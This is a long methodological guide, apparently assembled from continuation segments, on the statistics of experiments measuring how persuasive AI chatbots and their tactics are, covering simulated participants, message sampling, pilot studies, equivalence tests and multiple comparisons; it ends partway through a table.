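In the experiment by Doudkin and colleagues, a standard chatbot moved real participants by 1.4 points and fully simulated ones by about 10. If agents on a panel reacted like those simulated people, a sample that was 10% agents would show an effect of about 2.3 points, 60% too high. Agents that always repeated their initial answer would instead make a tactic look weaker than it is. They would also raise the correlation between initial and final answers, so the experiment would seem more precise.

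Agents can also distort a comparison of tactics if they respond to different tactics than people do. Recruiting more participants from the same panel does not help, because the share of agents stays the same. The team can report its results with and without suspected agents, but matching results are reassuring only to the extent that the screens work.

### Adding simulated participants

Treating simulated answers as extra participants can badly bias an estimate, especially since they cost almost nothing and a team could add thousands to a small human sample. If a team gave Doudkin and colleagues' real and fully simulated participants equal weight, the estimated effect of the standard chatbot would be 5.7 points instead of 1.4. Adding more simulated people would shrink the standard error without removing the bias.

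A safer method uses the simulation only to predict how real participants will respond. Before the persuasion attempt, an LLM receives a participant's initial rating, reasons and background, and predicts their final rating. Researchers then add this prediction to the regression alongside the initial rating. The prediction doesn't depend on the assigned tactic, so a poor prediction adds little or no precision but doesn't favour either tactic.

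The gain depends on what the LLM can predict beyond the initial answer. If its predictions correlate at 0.3 with the part of the final answers that the initial answers don't explain, the required sample falls by 0.3², or 9%, from 880 people per group to about 800. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 660. The other background variables that DiGiuseppe and Robison tried added very little, which is a reason to expect the smaller gain.

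Statisticians have also developed ways to include simulated people who have no human counterpart. In prediction-powered inference, the team simulates its real participants as well as a much larger group, and uses the real ones to correct the simulation:

estimated effect = simulated effect in the large group + (real effect − simulated effect among the real participants).

If the real participants are a random sample of the population that the large group represents, the simulation's average error cancels out. But the correction is estimated from the human sample, so it has sampling error. Even with unlimited simulated people, the gain in precision is therefore limited by how well the simulation predicts individual answers, much as in the regression. Giving a weak simulation full weight can make the estimate less precise than using the human data alone, so the team should let the data determine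 the weight.

The correction has to come from people exposed to the same tactic. A team that measures the simulation's error for facts and applies it to stories assumes the error is the same for both. The results of Doudkin and colleagues give little support for that assumption, since the simulated and real rankings of four tactics were nearly opposite.

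## How many messages and issues to test for each tactic

To compare two tactics, a team usually needs dozens of messages for each, spread over ten or more issues. With only one message per tactic, recruiting more people gives a more precise comparison of those two messages but does little to show which tactic would work better in new messages. LLMs can write hundreds of messages cheaply, so most teams no longer have a good reason to test only one per tactic.

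Suppose a team compares a message full of facts about Medicaid with one patient's story, and the story is 3 points more persuasive among 10,000 readers. Stories may be the better tactic, or this patient may have been unusually sympathetic. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who read a story read the same one.

Of the 29 survey experiments that *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023) classified, 97% used a single vignette (one short text or scenario). In 66%, the researchers might also have confused the feature they were studying with one they did not measure. Testing more messages solves the problem of relying on a single vignette, but not this confusion. If every story is also more emotional than every factual message, testing a hundred of each will not show whether the narrative or the emotion persuaded people.

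### A debate that began with language experiments

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the example of a memory researcher who averages each participant's score over a list of words, then runs an ordinary significance test. The test accounts for differences between people but not for differences in how easy the words are to remember, so it produces too many significant results that fail to reappear with new words.

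Communication researchers had the same argument about persuasive messages. According to *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999), Jackson and Jacobs called in 1983 for using several messages per treatment and treating differences between them as random variation in the analysis. Morley preferred single-message studies that a meta-analysis could combine later. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* (1988) replied that testing many messages in one study is more dependable, efficient and practical.

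Morley's approach can work in principle, since 30 studies with one message each could tell us as much about a tactic as one study with 30 messages. But it requires many teams to measure similar outcomes and publish their null results. Until enough teams do, each study supports a conclusion only about its own message.

The 1988 paper also rejects the charge that studies with many messages suffer from incurable experimenter bias. The bias is still a risk, because a researcher who favours stories may write better stories than factual messages, and writing more of them doesn't help. With an LLM, a team can reduce the risk by using prompts that differ only in the tactic and by testing the model's messages without selecting among them.

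Generating messages with an LLM also answers the old objection that researchers never draw their messages at random from a defined set. Messages generated from a fixed prompt are random draws from everything the model might write in response. The conclusion then applies to that model and prompt, and extending it to other writers still takes judgement.

### How much uncertainty the messages add

Let τ be the SD of the true effects of different messages that use the same tactic. If a team tests m messages, their average true effect differs from the tactic's long-run average by chance, with a variance of τ²/m. The n people who read them add sampling error with a variance of SD²/n. Both tactics contribute both kinds of error, so

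variance of the difference between two tactics = 2τ²/m + 2SD²/n.

Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. The best available estimate of τ is 3.42 points, from the 720-message megastudy by Hackenburg and colleagues. With one message per tactic, the first term alone gives the difference between two tactics a standard error of √2 × 3.42, or 4.8 points. If one tactic were 2 points more persuasive on average, its message would still be the less persuasive one about a third of the time.

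The megastudy's weakest models probably inflated this estimate. The analysis also had no separate term for particular combinations of model and issue, so if one model was especially good at arguing about the electoral college, the analysis would count most of that advantage as variation between messages. Models could also choose their own tactics, but this matters less, because removing an SD of 1.2 points (the spread across the eight instructions in the later conversation experiments) would lower τ only to 3.2.

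Human-made advertisements give a rough check. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed the Swayable archive and found that the true effects of advertisements had an SD of about half their average. At that ratio, an average effect of 6 points would have an SD of 3 points. A planner could reasonably use 3.42 as a cautious value and 1.5 as an optimistic one.

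The table shows the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited participants. It also gives the highest power any sample could reach to detect a true difference of 2 points, assuming the team already knows τ.

| Messages per tactic | Uncertainty left if τ = 3.42 | Highest power | Uncertainty left if τ = 1.5 | Highest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 7% | 2.1 points | 16% |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 26% | 0.7 points | 85% |
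| 30 | 0.9 points | 62% | 0.4 points | over 99% |
| 94 | 0.5 points | 98% | 0.2 points | over 99% |

Getting the uncertainty below half a point takes 94 messages per tactic at the higher value of τ and 18 at the lower value.

Judd and colleagues show that when the number of stimuli is fixed and small, adding participants does not guarantee adequate power, although many researchers expect it to. In one of their examples, the effect is d = 0.5 and differences between stimuli account for 30% of the variance. Their formula implies that power levels off at about 20% with eight stimuli in total, and at about 70% with 32.

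### What happens if the analysis ignores the messages

Treating messages as fixed means assuming that any future use of the tactic would involve the same texts. An ordinary comparison of two groups does this implicitly, and its standard error omits the first term of the variance formula. The next table gives the resulting false positive rate when two tactics are equally good on average, with 1,000 people per tactic and a residual SD of 16 points.

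| Messages per tactic | False positives if τ = 3.42 | False positives if τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 53% |
| 10 | 41% | 15% |
| 30 | 22% | 8% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |

Recruiting more people makes this worse. With ten messages per tactic, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people raises the rate at the higher value of τ from 41% to 77%. The significant results would be correct about the messages tested but misleading about the tactics.

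The remedy is to treat messages as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger set of possible messages. The analysis then estimates how much effects vary across messages and widens the confidence interval accordingly. With only a few messages, this estimate of variation is uncertain, so the analysis should also use a stricter threshold for significance. With five messages per tactic, the estimated effect would have to be about 2.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96.

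A study with one message per tactic cannot estimate τ, the standard deviation of effects across messages that use the same tactic, but a reader can use a value from other studies. Suppose a factual message beats a story by 3 points, with a reported interval of 1.6 to 4.4. If τ is 1.5, the interval for the difference between the tactics runs from −1.4 to 7.4.

### Dividing a budget between messages and people

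The formula also shows how to spend a fixed budget. The variance is lowest when

people per message = (SD/τ) × √(cost of a message / cost of a participant).

Suppose each participant costs $1 (five minutes at $12 an hour) and the team has $5,000 per tactic. If human writers charge $50 per message and τ is 3.42, the best plan is about 60 messages and 2,000 people per tactic, which gives a standard error of 0.8 points.

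An LLM can write a message for a fraction of a cent, and most of the cost comes from checking it. The table assumes that someone spends five minutes checking each message, which also costs $1.

| Messages per tactic | People per tactic | People per message | Standard error if τ = 3.42 | Standard error if τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4.85 points | 2.14 points |
| 10 | 4,990 | 499 | 1.56 points | 0.74 points |
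| 30 | 4,970 | 166 | 0.94 points | 0.50 points |
| 100 | 4,900 | 49 | 0.58 points | 0.39 points |
| 300 | 4,700 | 16 | 0.43 points | 0.35 points |
| 880 | 4,120 | 5 | 0.39 points | 0.36 points |

Going from one message to 100 costs only as much as 99 participants and removes most of the error. Adding messages beyond 300 reduces the error only slightly more. A team that does not know τ can therefore choose 100 to 300 messages with little risk of wasting money.

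At the extreme, every participant reads a different message. Even with τ at 3.42, this design needs only 4.6% more people than if all messages were equally persuasive, because the variation between messages is small compared with the variation between people. The ordinary significance test is also correct for this design, as Clark pointed out and R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* confirms. However, researchers must either check thousands of messages or accept that some will be off topic or use the wrong tactic.

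The same logic applies when each person reads several messages. Judd and colleagues point out that if 30 people each respond to 15 stimuli, the study can use as few as 15 different stimuli or as many as 450, and that using 450 gives more power if stimuli vary. When 450 are too many to prepare, they suggest splitting participants into three groups of ten and giving each group its own 15, for a total of 45.

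An LLM writes new replies in every conversation, so each person receives a different message. If each conversation starts afresh, the ordinary standard error already includes this variation, but not variation between the prompts, issues or model versions that many conversations share.

### Prompts, issues and model versions

A hundred messages from one prompt may all have the same flaw. For example, a prompt that asks for "a personal anecdote" might lead the model to write about implausibly virtuous patients every time. If differently worded prompts for the same tactic have true effects with an SD of 1 point, using one prompt per tactic leaves 1.4 points of uncertainty in the difference between two tactics, however many messages the model writes. Using ten prompts per tactic reduces this to 0.45 points. The megastudy used three slightly different prompts for each combination of model and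 issue, so its estimate of τ already includes some variation between prompts.

It helps that a team can argue about the same issues with both tactics. If each tactic covers all ten issues, statisticians call tactics and issues crossed, meaning that every level of one factor appears with every level of the other. Messages are usually nested within tactics, because a particular story belongs only to the story group.

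Testing both tactics on the same issues removes the variation between issues that affects both tactics equally. In the megastudy, the average effect of a message varied between issues with an SD of 2.32 points. If facts and stories were tested on separate sets of ten issues, this variation would add about 1 point of uncertainty to the comparison, because one tactic might get issues on which people are easier to persuade.

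What does not cancel is any difference in the tactics' relative advantage from one issue to the next. Facts may work better than stories on pensions but worse on assisted suicide. If this advantage has an SD of ω across issues, testing k shared issues adds ω²/k to the variance:

variance of the difference = ω²/k + 2τ²/m + 2SD²/n.

There is no good estimate of ω for tactics, but the megastudy measured a similar quantity for model size. The advantage of larger models averaged 1.26 points per unit of log size and varied between issues with an SD of 0.87, or about 70% of the average. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this variation may arise partly because effects of every kind are larger on issues where people are easier to persuade. If a tactic's 2-point advantage varied by the same proportion, ω would be about 1.4 points. Testing a single issue would then leave 1.4 points of uncertainty,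 and testing ten would leave 0.4.

With that value, τ at 3.42 and a residual SD of 16, detecting a 2-point difference takes roughly 20 issues, 200 messages per tactic and 1,750 people per tactic. The calculation that ignored issues and messages gave 1,000 people per tactic. The extra 750 are worth recruiting because the larger design supports a conclusion about the tactics in general.

In the statistical language R, a team could fit the corresponding model as

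`final ~ tactic + initial + (1 + tactic | issue) + (1 | message)`.

The first bracket lets both the average score and the tactic's advantage vary between issues. The second lets the average score vary between messages that use the same tactic on the same issue, if each message has its own label. A team that leaves `tactic` out of the first bracket assumes that the tactic's advantage is the same on every issue. If the advantage does vary, the interval will be too narrow.

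Messages for different tactics can also share material. A team could ask an LLM to present one argument for abolishing the electoral college both as a list of facts and as a story. If the effects of the paired versions correlate at 0.5, the comparison needs half as many messages, 47 per tactic instead of 94. But an argument that works well as a list of facts may make a poor story, so the pairing may put one tactic at a disadvantage.

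The conclusion a team wants to draw determines whether it should treat a factor as random. In a test about one referendum, the issue is fixed, so the team doesn't need to sample others. A developer deciding whether to release a model can treat that model as fixed, but the result may not apply to the next version. The gain from facts and evidence varied greatly between models, so testing a general claim about a tactic requires several models as well as several issues.

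### Whether a ranking of messages carries over

A team that has found its most persuasive messages may want to know whether they would also work best on other people. Two audiences can differ in how much messages move them but still rank the messages in the same order. If a factual message moves Democrats by 6 points and Republicans by 3, while a story moves them by 4 and 2, the factual message is more persuasive in both groups. The ranking changes only if some messages do relatively better with one group than with the other, which researchers call rank heterogeneity.

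*What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) draws on large survey experiments covering several elections and policy issues. Hewitt finds that one campaign message can be many times more effective than another with the same goal, but none of the many theories he tested reliably identifies the stronger messages. Moral reframing, which fits arguments to a particular group's values, should make messages rank differently in different groups, but its results were mixed across issues.

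Different groups could still rank messages differently, in ways that no theory predicted. There is stronger evidence that context matters. Hewitt concludes that what works depends on the issue, and recommends that studies cover several. The features of successful advertisements in the Swayable archive also changed between elections, so a ranking from one issue or election year doesn't reliably predict the ranking in another.

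Researchers can easily mistake sampling error for rank heterogeneity. Suppose two audiences respond identically to every message, τ is 1.5, the residual SD is 16, and 30 people in each audience read each message. Sampling error would reduce the expected correlation between the two audiences' estimated effects to about 0.2, and a team could easily conclude that the audiences respond best to different messages. Raising the expected correlation to 0.8 would require about 455 readers per message in each audience.

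Ranking messages therefore needs a very different design from comparing tactics. Five readers per message can be enough to compare two tactics across hundreds of messages, but that is far too few to judge any one message. A team that wants to do both could test many messages on a few readers each, then test a smaller set on several hundred new readers each.

Even a perfectly measured ranking is less useful for a new audience if the messages' true effects differ there. With τ at 1.5, the best of ten messages will typically be about 2.3 points more persuasive than their average. If true effects in the original and new audiences have a correlation of 0.5, that message's expected advantage in the new audience is about 1.2 points. It is still the best choice without further testing, but a team that cares about a particular audience should recruit that audience for the final test.

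## Why a small pilot can make a tactic look harmless

A pilot is a small first study that a team runs to test its materials or decide whether a larger study is worthwhile. With 50 people per group, a pilot will miss most persuasion tactics that work, and the few it detects will look much stronger than they are. A null result from a pilot this small is therefore very weak evidence that a tactic is safe, and the pilot's effect estimate is a poor basis for planning the main study.

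### A pilot with 50 people per group

Suppose 50 people read a message that uses the tactic, another 50 read nothing, and the SD is 25 points. The standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/50), or 5 points, so an estimate must reach 9.8 points to be significant. The average AI conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved people by 9.4 points, and this pilot would have only 47% power to detect an effect of that size. Its power is 21% for a 5.77-point effect, the average for a message in the 720-message megastudy. For a 2-point effect its power is 7%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result when a tactic has no effect. Adjusting for pre-treatment attitudes helps, but even if that reduces the residual SD to 16 points, the power for a 2-point effect is only 10%.

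If the pilot's estimate is exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −9.8 to 9.8 points. That range includes most of the effects that large experiments have found. The team can reasonably rule out an effect of 15 points, which GPT-4.5 produced when it used facts and evidence, but it can't conclude that the tactic has no effect. The estimate will even be negative in about one pilot in three if the true effect is 2 points, and one in eight if it is 5.77, so a team could easily decide that a working tactic backfires.

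A nonsignificant pilot is only weak evidence that the tactic has no effect. Suppose a team initially thinks the tactic is equally likely to have no effect or an effect of 5.77 points. The pilot will be nonsignificant 95% of the time if there is no effect and 79% of the time if the effect is 5.77 points. A nonsignificant result therefore raises the probability of no effect from 50% to only 55%. With 295 people per group, a nonsignificant result would raise it to 83%.

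Repeating the pilot doesn't help much if people only count the nonsignificant results. If three teams each run this pilot on a tactic with a true effect of 5.77 points, there is a 49% chance that all three get a nonsignificant result, which readers might take as strong evidence that the tactic doesn't work. Pooling the data from the three pilots would be better, but would still give only 52% power.

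The same problem arises when an improvement found in simulation seems to vanish with real users. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making LLMs better at inferring what a user thinks and feels. They found modest gains in simulated counselling conversations, then asked 100 people to rank replies from different versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B over three rounds. They conclude that the gains are often too subtle for users to notice. That may be true, but only about 50 people ranked each model's replies. If people preferred the improved version to the original 55% of the time, 150 independent rankings would have only a 23% chance of detecting that preference, and three rankings by the same person are not fully independent.

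### Significant results that exaggerate

Small pilots can also make a tactic look more powerful than it is. Only estimates above 9.8 points (or below −9.8) are significant, so if the true effect is 2 points, any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 4.9 times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating two quantities for any study. The Type S error is the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign, and the Type M error, or exaggeration ratio, is the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the effect's size. The table gives both for the pilot.

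| True effect | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 11.9 points | 5.9 times | 13% |
| 5.77 points | 21% | 12.6 points | 2.2 times | 0.4% |
| 9.4 points | 47% | 13.7 points | 1.5 times | under 0.1% |

Significant estimates average 12 to 14 points whichever of these effects is true, so a team that gets a significant result from this pilot learns little about how strong the tactic is. Significant results carry a serious risk of pointing the wrong way only when power is extremely low. Once power reaches 10%, fewer than 5% of them do.

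These calculations need an assumed true effect, which has to come from outside the pilot. A team that took its pilot's 12-point estimate as the true effect would calculate 67% power and little exaggeration. Using effects from large experiments avoids this circularity. The University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* attributes much of the problem to researchers assuming effects that are too large and collecting noisy data.

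Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, explains that he would not typically use these tools because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by similar remarks, since the 2014 paper recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. Gelman's reservation also suggests a remedy for the exaggeration, which comes from selecting significant results. If every team reported its estimate and interval whatever the result, the estimates from many such pilots would average out at the true effect.

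### Planning the main study from the pilot's estimate

Many teams use the pilot's estimate of the effect to calculate the sample size for the main study. If the true effect is 5.77 points, the main study needs about 295 people per group. But about a third of pilots will give an estimate more than one standard error from the truth. An estimate one standard error too high (10.8 points) leads to a main study with 85 people per group, while one that is too low by the same amount (0.8 points) leads to about 16,500 per group.

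Few teams will recruit 33,000 people because of a pilot. They are more likely to drop the tactic, while teams with a high estimate go ahead with a main study that is too small. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. For example, a team that can afford up to 500 people per group will go ahead only if the pilot's estimate is at least 4.4 points:

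- In 39% of cases the estimate is lower and the team gives up, although it could easily have afforded the 295 people per group that it needed.
- When the team goes ahead, the pilot's estimate averages 9 points and the main study has an average power of 52%, not the 80% that the team calculated.
- The chance that the tactic passes both stages is therefore only about 32%.

A pilot with a statistically significant result can be particularly misleading. If the true effect is 2 points and the pilot estimates 12, the sample-size formula gives 68 people per group, and the main study will have 8% power. It will probably find no significant effect, and the team may decide that the pilot was a fluke and the tactic is harmless.

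Albers and Lakens also advise against using η² to plan a study. η² is the share of the variation in answers that the difference between groups explains. Chance makes the groups differ slightly even when the tactic does nothing, so η² is too high on average, especially in small samples. With two groups of 50 and no true effect, it averages about 1%, which corresponds to d = 0.2, or 5 points. Two alternative measures, ω² and ε², correct most of this bias but don't remove the pilot's sampling error.

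#### A pretest that predicted the wrong interaction

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* shows how a pretest can mislead researchers about an interaction. The study measured what people think of campaign outreach, not whether it persuades them. In the pretest, persuasive intent widened the gap between AI and human outreach by 0.40 points, and the team planned for an interaction of that size. It also had a theoretical reason to expect that persuasive intent would make people object more strongly to AI.

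The main experiment tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom, and measured six outcomes on seven-point scales. Four interactions were significant, all in the British sample and all in the opposite direction from the prediction. All 12 confidence intervals exclude interactions larger than 0.21 points in the predicted direction, so the results are inconsistent with the pretest's 0.40 for every outcome.

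The pretest was a better guide to the main effect of using AI. It gave an average difference of 0.55 points between AI and human outreach, and the main study found differences of 0.19 to 0.58 on the five outcomes where the effect was significant. Interactions are much harder to estimate from a pretest. Even with 50 people in each of four groups and an SD of 1.2, the standard error of an interaction is 0.34 points, so an estimate of 0.40 could easily be due to chance. The planning error mattered little here because the main study was large enough to show that the prediction was wrong.

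#### A pilot whose estimated effects the team replaced

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* took the safer approach of planning its main study around target effect sizes instead of the effects seen in its 57-person pilot. The team still used the pilot's estimates of how much participants and claims vary. In the main study, each participant judged 24 claims before and after reading an AI response to each one. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded.

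The team chose target effects that seemed plausible and did not argue that smaller ones would be unimportant. They also assumed that a more confident tone would make people more likely to switch to the AI's side, but highly confident answers were less effective at this. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief.

### Argyle and colleagues' null result

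Argyle and colleagues ran a much larger and better study than the pilot above, but their null results raise the same question. In May 2024 they tested GPT-4 on 1,862 Americans who gave their views on immigration and 1,819 who gave their views on whether teachers should bring politics into the classroom. The AI always argued against the person's initial position. The team compared four methods:

- a generic message
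- a message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which the AI asked questions to help people persuade themselves

The control groups read or chatted about board games. The first three methods had similar effects and the motivational interview was often the weakest, although the team had expected it to be the most persuasive and the generic message the least. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. With far larger samples, Hackenburg and colleagues later found that conversations were about 3 points more persuasive than messages.

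#### What the study could have detected

Each method had between 307 and 318 participants per study. The difference a sample this size can detect depends on the SD of the outcome, which here is the change in each person's answers. The table shows how much the SD matters, assuming 313 people per method in each study and a true difference of 2.94 points, the advantage of conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

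| SD | Detectable with 80% power in one study | Power for 2.94 points in one study | Detectable in both studies combined | Power for 2.94 points in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 2.0 points | 98% | 1.4 points | over 99% |
| 16 points | 3.6 points | 63% | 2.5 points | 90% |
| 25 points | 5.6 points | 31% | 4.0 points | 55% |

Argyle and colleagues state that their design was well powered to detect differences of at least 2 points, and a later calculation gave a limit of about 1.5 points. If the 2-point figure applies to each study separately, the changes in people's answers would have had an SD of about 9 points. That is much smaller than the residual SD of 16 in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but it is possible if many people gave the same answers twice. In that case, each study's sample was large enough to detect a 3-point advantage for conversation, so a small sample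 cannot explain why neither study found one.

But 3 points may be the wrong difference to look for. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations moved people about 50% more than messages did. If a message moves people by only 3 points, as in Argyle and colleagues' study, a conversation that is 50% more persuasive moves them by 4.5. That 1.5-point difference is about the smallest that Argyle and colleagues say they could detect. If their study had 80% power for a 2-point difference, it had 56% power for 1.5 points. Their results are therefore strong evidence against a 3-point advantage for conversation in this setting, but much weaker evidence against a 50% advantage.

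The null result for tailoring is easier to reconcile with the larger experiments, where information about the participant added 0.43 points. If a single study by Argyle and colleagues had 80% power to detect a 2-point difference, it had only about 9% power to detect a difference of 0.43 points. They acknowledge that they may have missed very small differences, but argue that theories of persuasion usually predict larger ones.

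#### Differences in design

The gap most plausibly arose because the conversations in the two sets of experiments contained different amounts of information. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept the arguments similar across their methods. When they had GPT-4o summarise each text's main argument in a sentence, the summaries of messages and conversations overlapped heavily. Their participants also spent at most a few minutes with the AI, compared with an average of nine minutes in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations. If conversations persuade mainly by giving people more facts, a short conversation that makes the same case as a message should have little advantage over it. But a one-sentence summary can't show how many facts a text contains, so this explanation remains untested.

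The issues may also have mattered, because most Americans have heard many arguments about immigration, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues included hundreds of less familiar policies. This familiarity could explain why all the effects were smaller in the American study, and smaller effects leave less room for differences between methods. Argyle and colleagues also used GPT-4 and told it to argue like an ordinary citizen, while the later experiments used newer models and a range of instructions.

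Argyle and colleagues always argued against the person's initial position. This should have made the American effects larger, because people who disagreed at the start moved more than average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Trying to persuade people who already agreed therefore doesn't explain why the American effects were smaller.

The two teams' results do agree that asking questions before arguing is relatively unpersuasive. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview resembled deep canvassing, the least persuasive of Hackenburg and colleagues' eight instructions. Argyle and colleagues also told the model not to introduce new arguments in the interview, so its weak effect is consistent with the idea that persuasion comes mostly from information.

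A planner should not treat either result as the general advantage of conversation until an experiment varies the format and the amount of information separately.

### What would justify reassurance

To show that a tactic has little effect, a team needs an equivalence test. It sets bounds, such as −2 and 2 points, beyond which an effect would matter. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject effects below the lower bound and one to reject effects above the upper. If both are significant at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the effect lies within the bounds. Both tests are significant exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval fits within the bounds.

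For 80% power when the true effect is zero, the sample size is

n per group = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² × SD² / bound².

The first number is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The second is larger than the usual 0.84 because the test can fail at either bound, so the team must keep the chance of failure at each bound to 10%.

| Bounds | People per group if SD = 25 | People per group if SD = 16 |
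|---|---|---|
| ±4 points | 670 | 270 |
| ±2 points | 2,680 | 1,100 |
| ±1 point | 10,700 | 4,390 |

A small pilot cannot pass such a test, whatever its result, because its 90% interval is too wide to fit within ±2 points. With 50 people per group, the interval extends 8.2 points to either side of the estimate. The study would need at least 850 people per group for the interval to fit, and at that size it would pass only if the estimate were almost exactly zero.

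Failing the test does not show that a tactic is dangerous. A true effect of 1 point is inside the bounds, but with 2,680 people per group the test succeeds only 43% of the time. A team that expects a small effect should therefore recruit more people or admit that the result may be inconclusive. If the team only needs to know whether the tactic persuades too much, it can test the upper bound alone, which takes about 1,930 people per group.

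#### A planned example

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a July 2026 experiment that included both an equivalence test and an ordinary test for a difference. The experiment recruited 1,500 British adults to chat with GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, about one of 60 policies. The model used Hackenburg and colleagues' facts-and-evidence instruction. A third of participants received no disclosure, a third saw a prominent label saying they were talking to an AI, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion.

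The team predicted that the AI label alone would make no meaningful difference, and set bounds of ±3.7 points before collecting data. These bounds equal d = ±0.15 at the pilot's SD of 24.5. Simulations gave 89.4% power if the true effect was zero. The final answers were more spread out, with an SD of 27, so the real power was probably closer to 83%.

The label changed persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This is well within the bounds of ±3.7 points, so the study supports the claim that the label has little effect. Those bounds may be too wide, though. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label, so a label could have prevented more than a quarter of the persuasion and still counted as having no meaningful effect. The data also support tighter bounds of ±2.1 points, about a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The interval narrowly excludes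 a 2-point reduction, which can reassure readers who think a reduction of that size matters.

Telling people about the chatbot's intent and instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), leaving about half of the original effect.

This second result makes the null result for the label more convincing. An equivalence test can succeed because the experiment was badly run. If participants skip the messages or the model refuses to argue, every effect shrinks towards zero and a harmful tactic looks harmless. Here the same procedure detected a large difference between two kinds of disclosure, so participants were paying attention. Of those shown the label, 97.8% remembered it. It probably made no difference because 98% of people who weren't shown it also knew they were talking to an AI.

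A team testing a possibly manipulative tactic can include a group exposed to something known to persuade, such as the facts-and-evidence instruction. If that group's views don't change either, a null result for the tactic is not reassuring.

### What pilots are good for

A pilot is much better at estimating the spread of answers than the effect of a tactic. With 100 people in total and a true SD of 25 points, the 95% interval for the SD typically runs from about 22 to 29. A sample size calculated from the pilot's SD will usually be within about a third of the correct one. If the initial and final answers correlate at 0.8, the interval for that correlation is about 0.72 to 0.86. A study that needs 880 people per group might then plan for between 630 and 1,190, which is a manageable error. A guide from the University of Geneva recommends using pilots to estimate reference values like this correlation,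 then repeating the sample size calculation with both ends of the interval to compare optimistic and pessimistic assumptions.

The power calculation should use the smallest effect of interest, which does not depend on the pilot. The pilot's own sample size needs a different justification, since the pilot cannot have adequate power to detect the tactic's effect. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, lists six ways to justify a sample size, including limited resources and a desired level of accuracy. Accuracy suits a pilot because the team can recruit enough people to estimate the standard deviation with sufficient precision.

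A pilot also helps the team find practical problems before they spoil an expensive study. The team can find out how long conversations last, whether people understand the questions and whether many already rate the policy 100 out of 100. A pilot can also give a rough dropout rate, although if five of 100 people leave, the true rate could be between about 2% and 11%.

In the disclosure study's pilot, some conversations did not start as intended. The team then generated at least five opening messages for each policy and found that GPT-5.6-terra refused to argue for one version of a flat tax in five of ten attempts. If half of the conversations on an issue contain no persuasion, the measured effect for that issue will be roughly halved. The team reworded the policy, and the model argued for it in all ten new attempts.

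Ten successes in ten attempts is itself a small sample, compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 26%. But these checks need no participants, so a team can run them hundreds of times. If the model complied in all of 300 attempts, the refusal rate would almost certainly be below about 1%. In the main study, the model declined to argue in five of the 1,500 conversations.

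## Testing many tactics at once and identifying the strongest

An experiment that compares eight tactics with one another needs about twice as many people per tactic as one that compares a single pair. Even then, the estimated effect of the top-ranked tactic will usually be too high. Researchers can correct for this by pulling the estimates towards their average, and should also retest the top tactic on new people.

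### Correcting for many comparisons

Eight tactics make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If all eight are equally persuasive and the team tests every pair at the usual 5% level, it has about a 51% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The Bonferroni correction brings this down to 5% or less by dividing the 5% among the comparisons, so that each pair needs a P-value below 0.0018. An estimate must then be 3.12 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, which multiplies the required sample by

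(3.12 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 2.0.

The table gives the sample needed to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power and a residual SD of 16 points.

| What the team tests | Comparisons | Standard errors needed | People per tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair fixed in advance | 1 | 1.96 | 1,000 |
| Three pairs fixed in advance | 3 | 2.39 | 1,340 |
| Seven tactics against a basic prompt | 7 | 2.69 | 1,600 |
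| Every pair | 28 | 3.12 | 2,010 |

A team that recruits 1,000 people per tactic and only later decides to correct for all 28 pairs has 37% power instead of 80%.

Holm's method protects against false positives just as strongly as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest P-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons. If that result is significant, it compares the next smallest with 5% divided by one less than that number, and continues in this way until a result is not significant. A team can plan its sample size with Bonferroni, which is simpler, and analyse the data with Holm.

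The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With m comparisons, it finds the largest i such that the i-th smallest P-value is at most i × 5% / m, then counts that result and all those with smaller P-values as significant.

Suppose a team compares seven tactics with a basic prompt and gets P-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.025, 0.040, 0.20 and 0.60.

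| Method | Significant results | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
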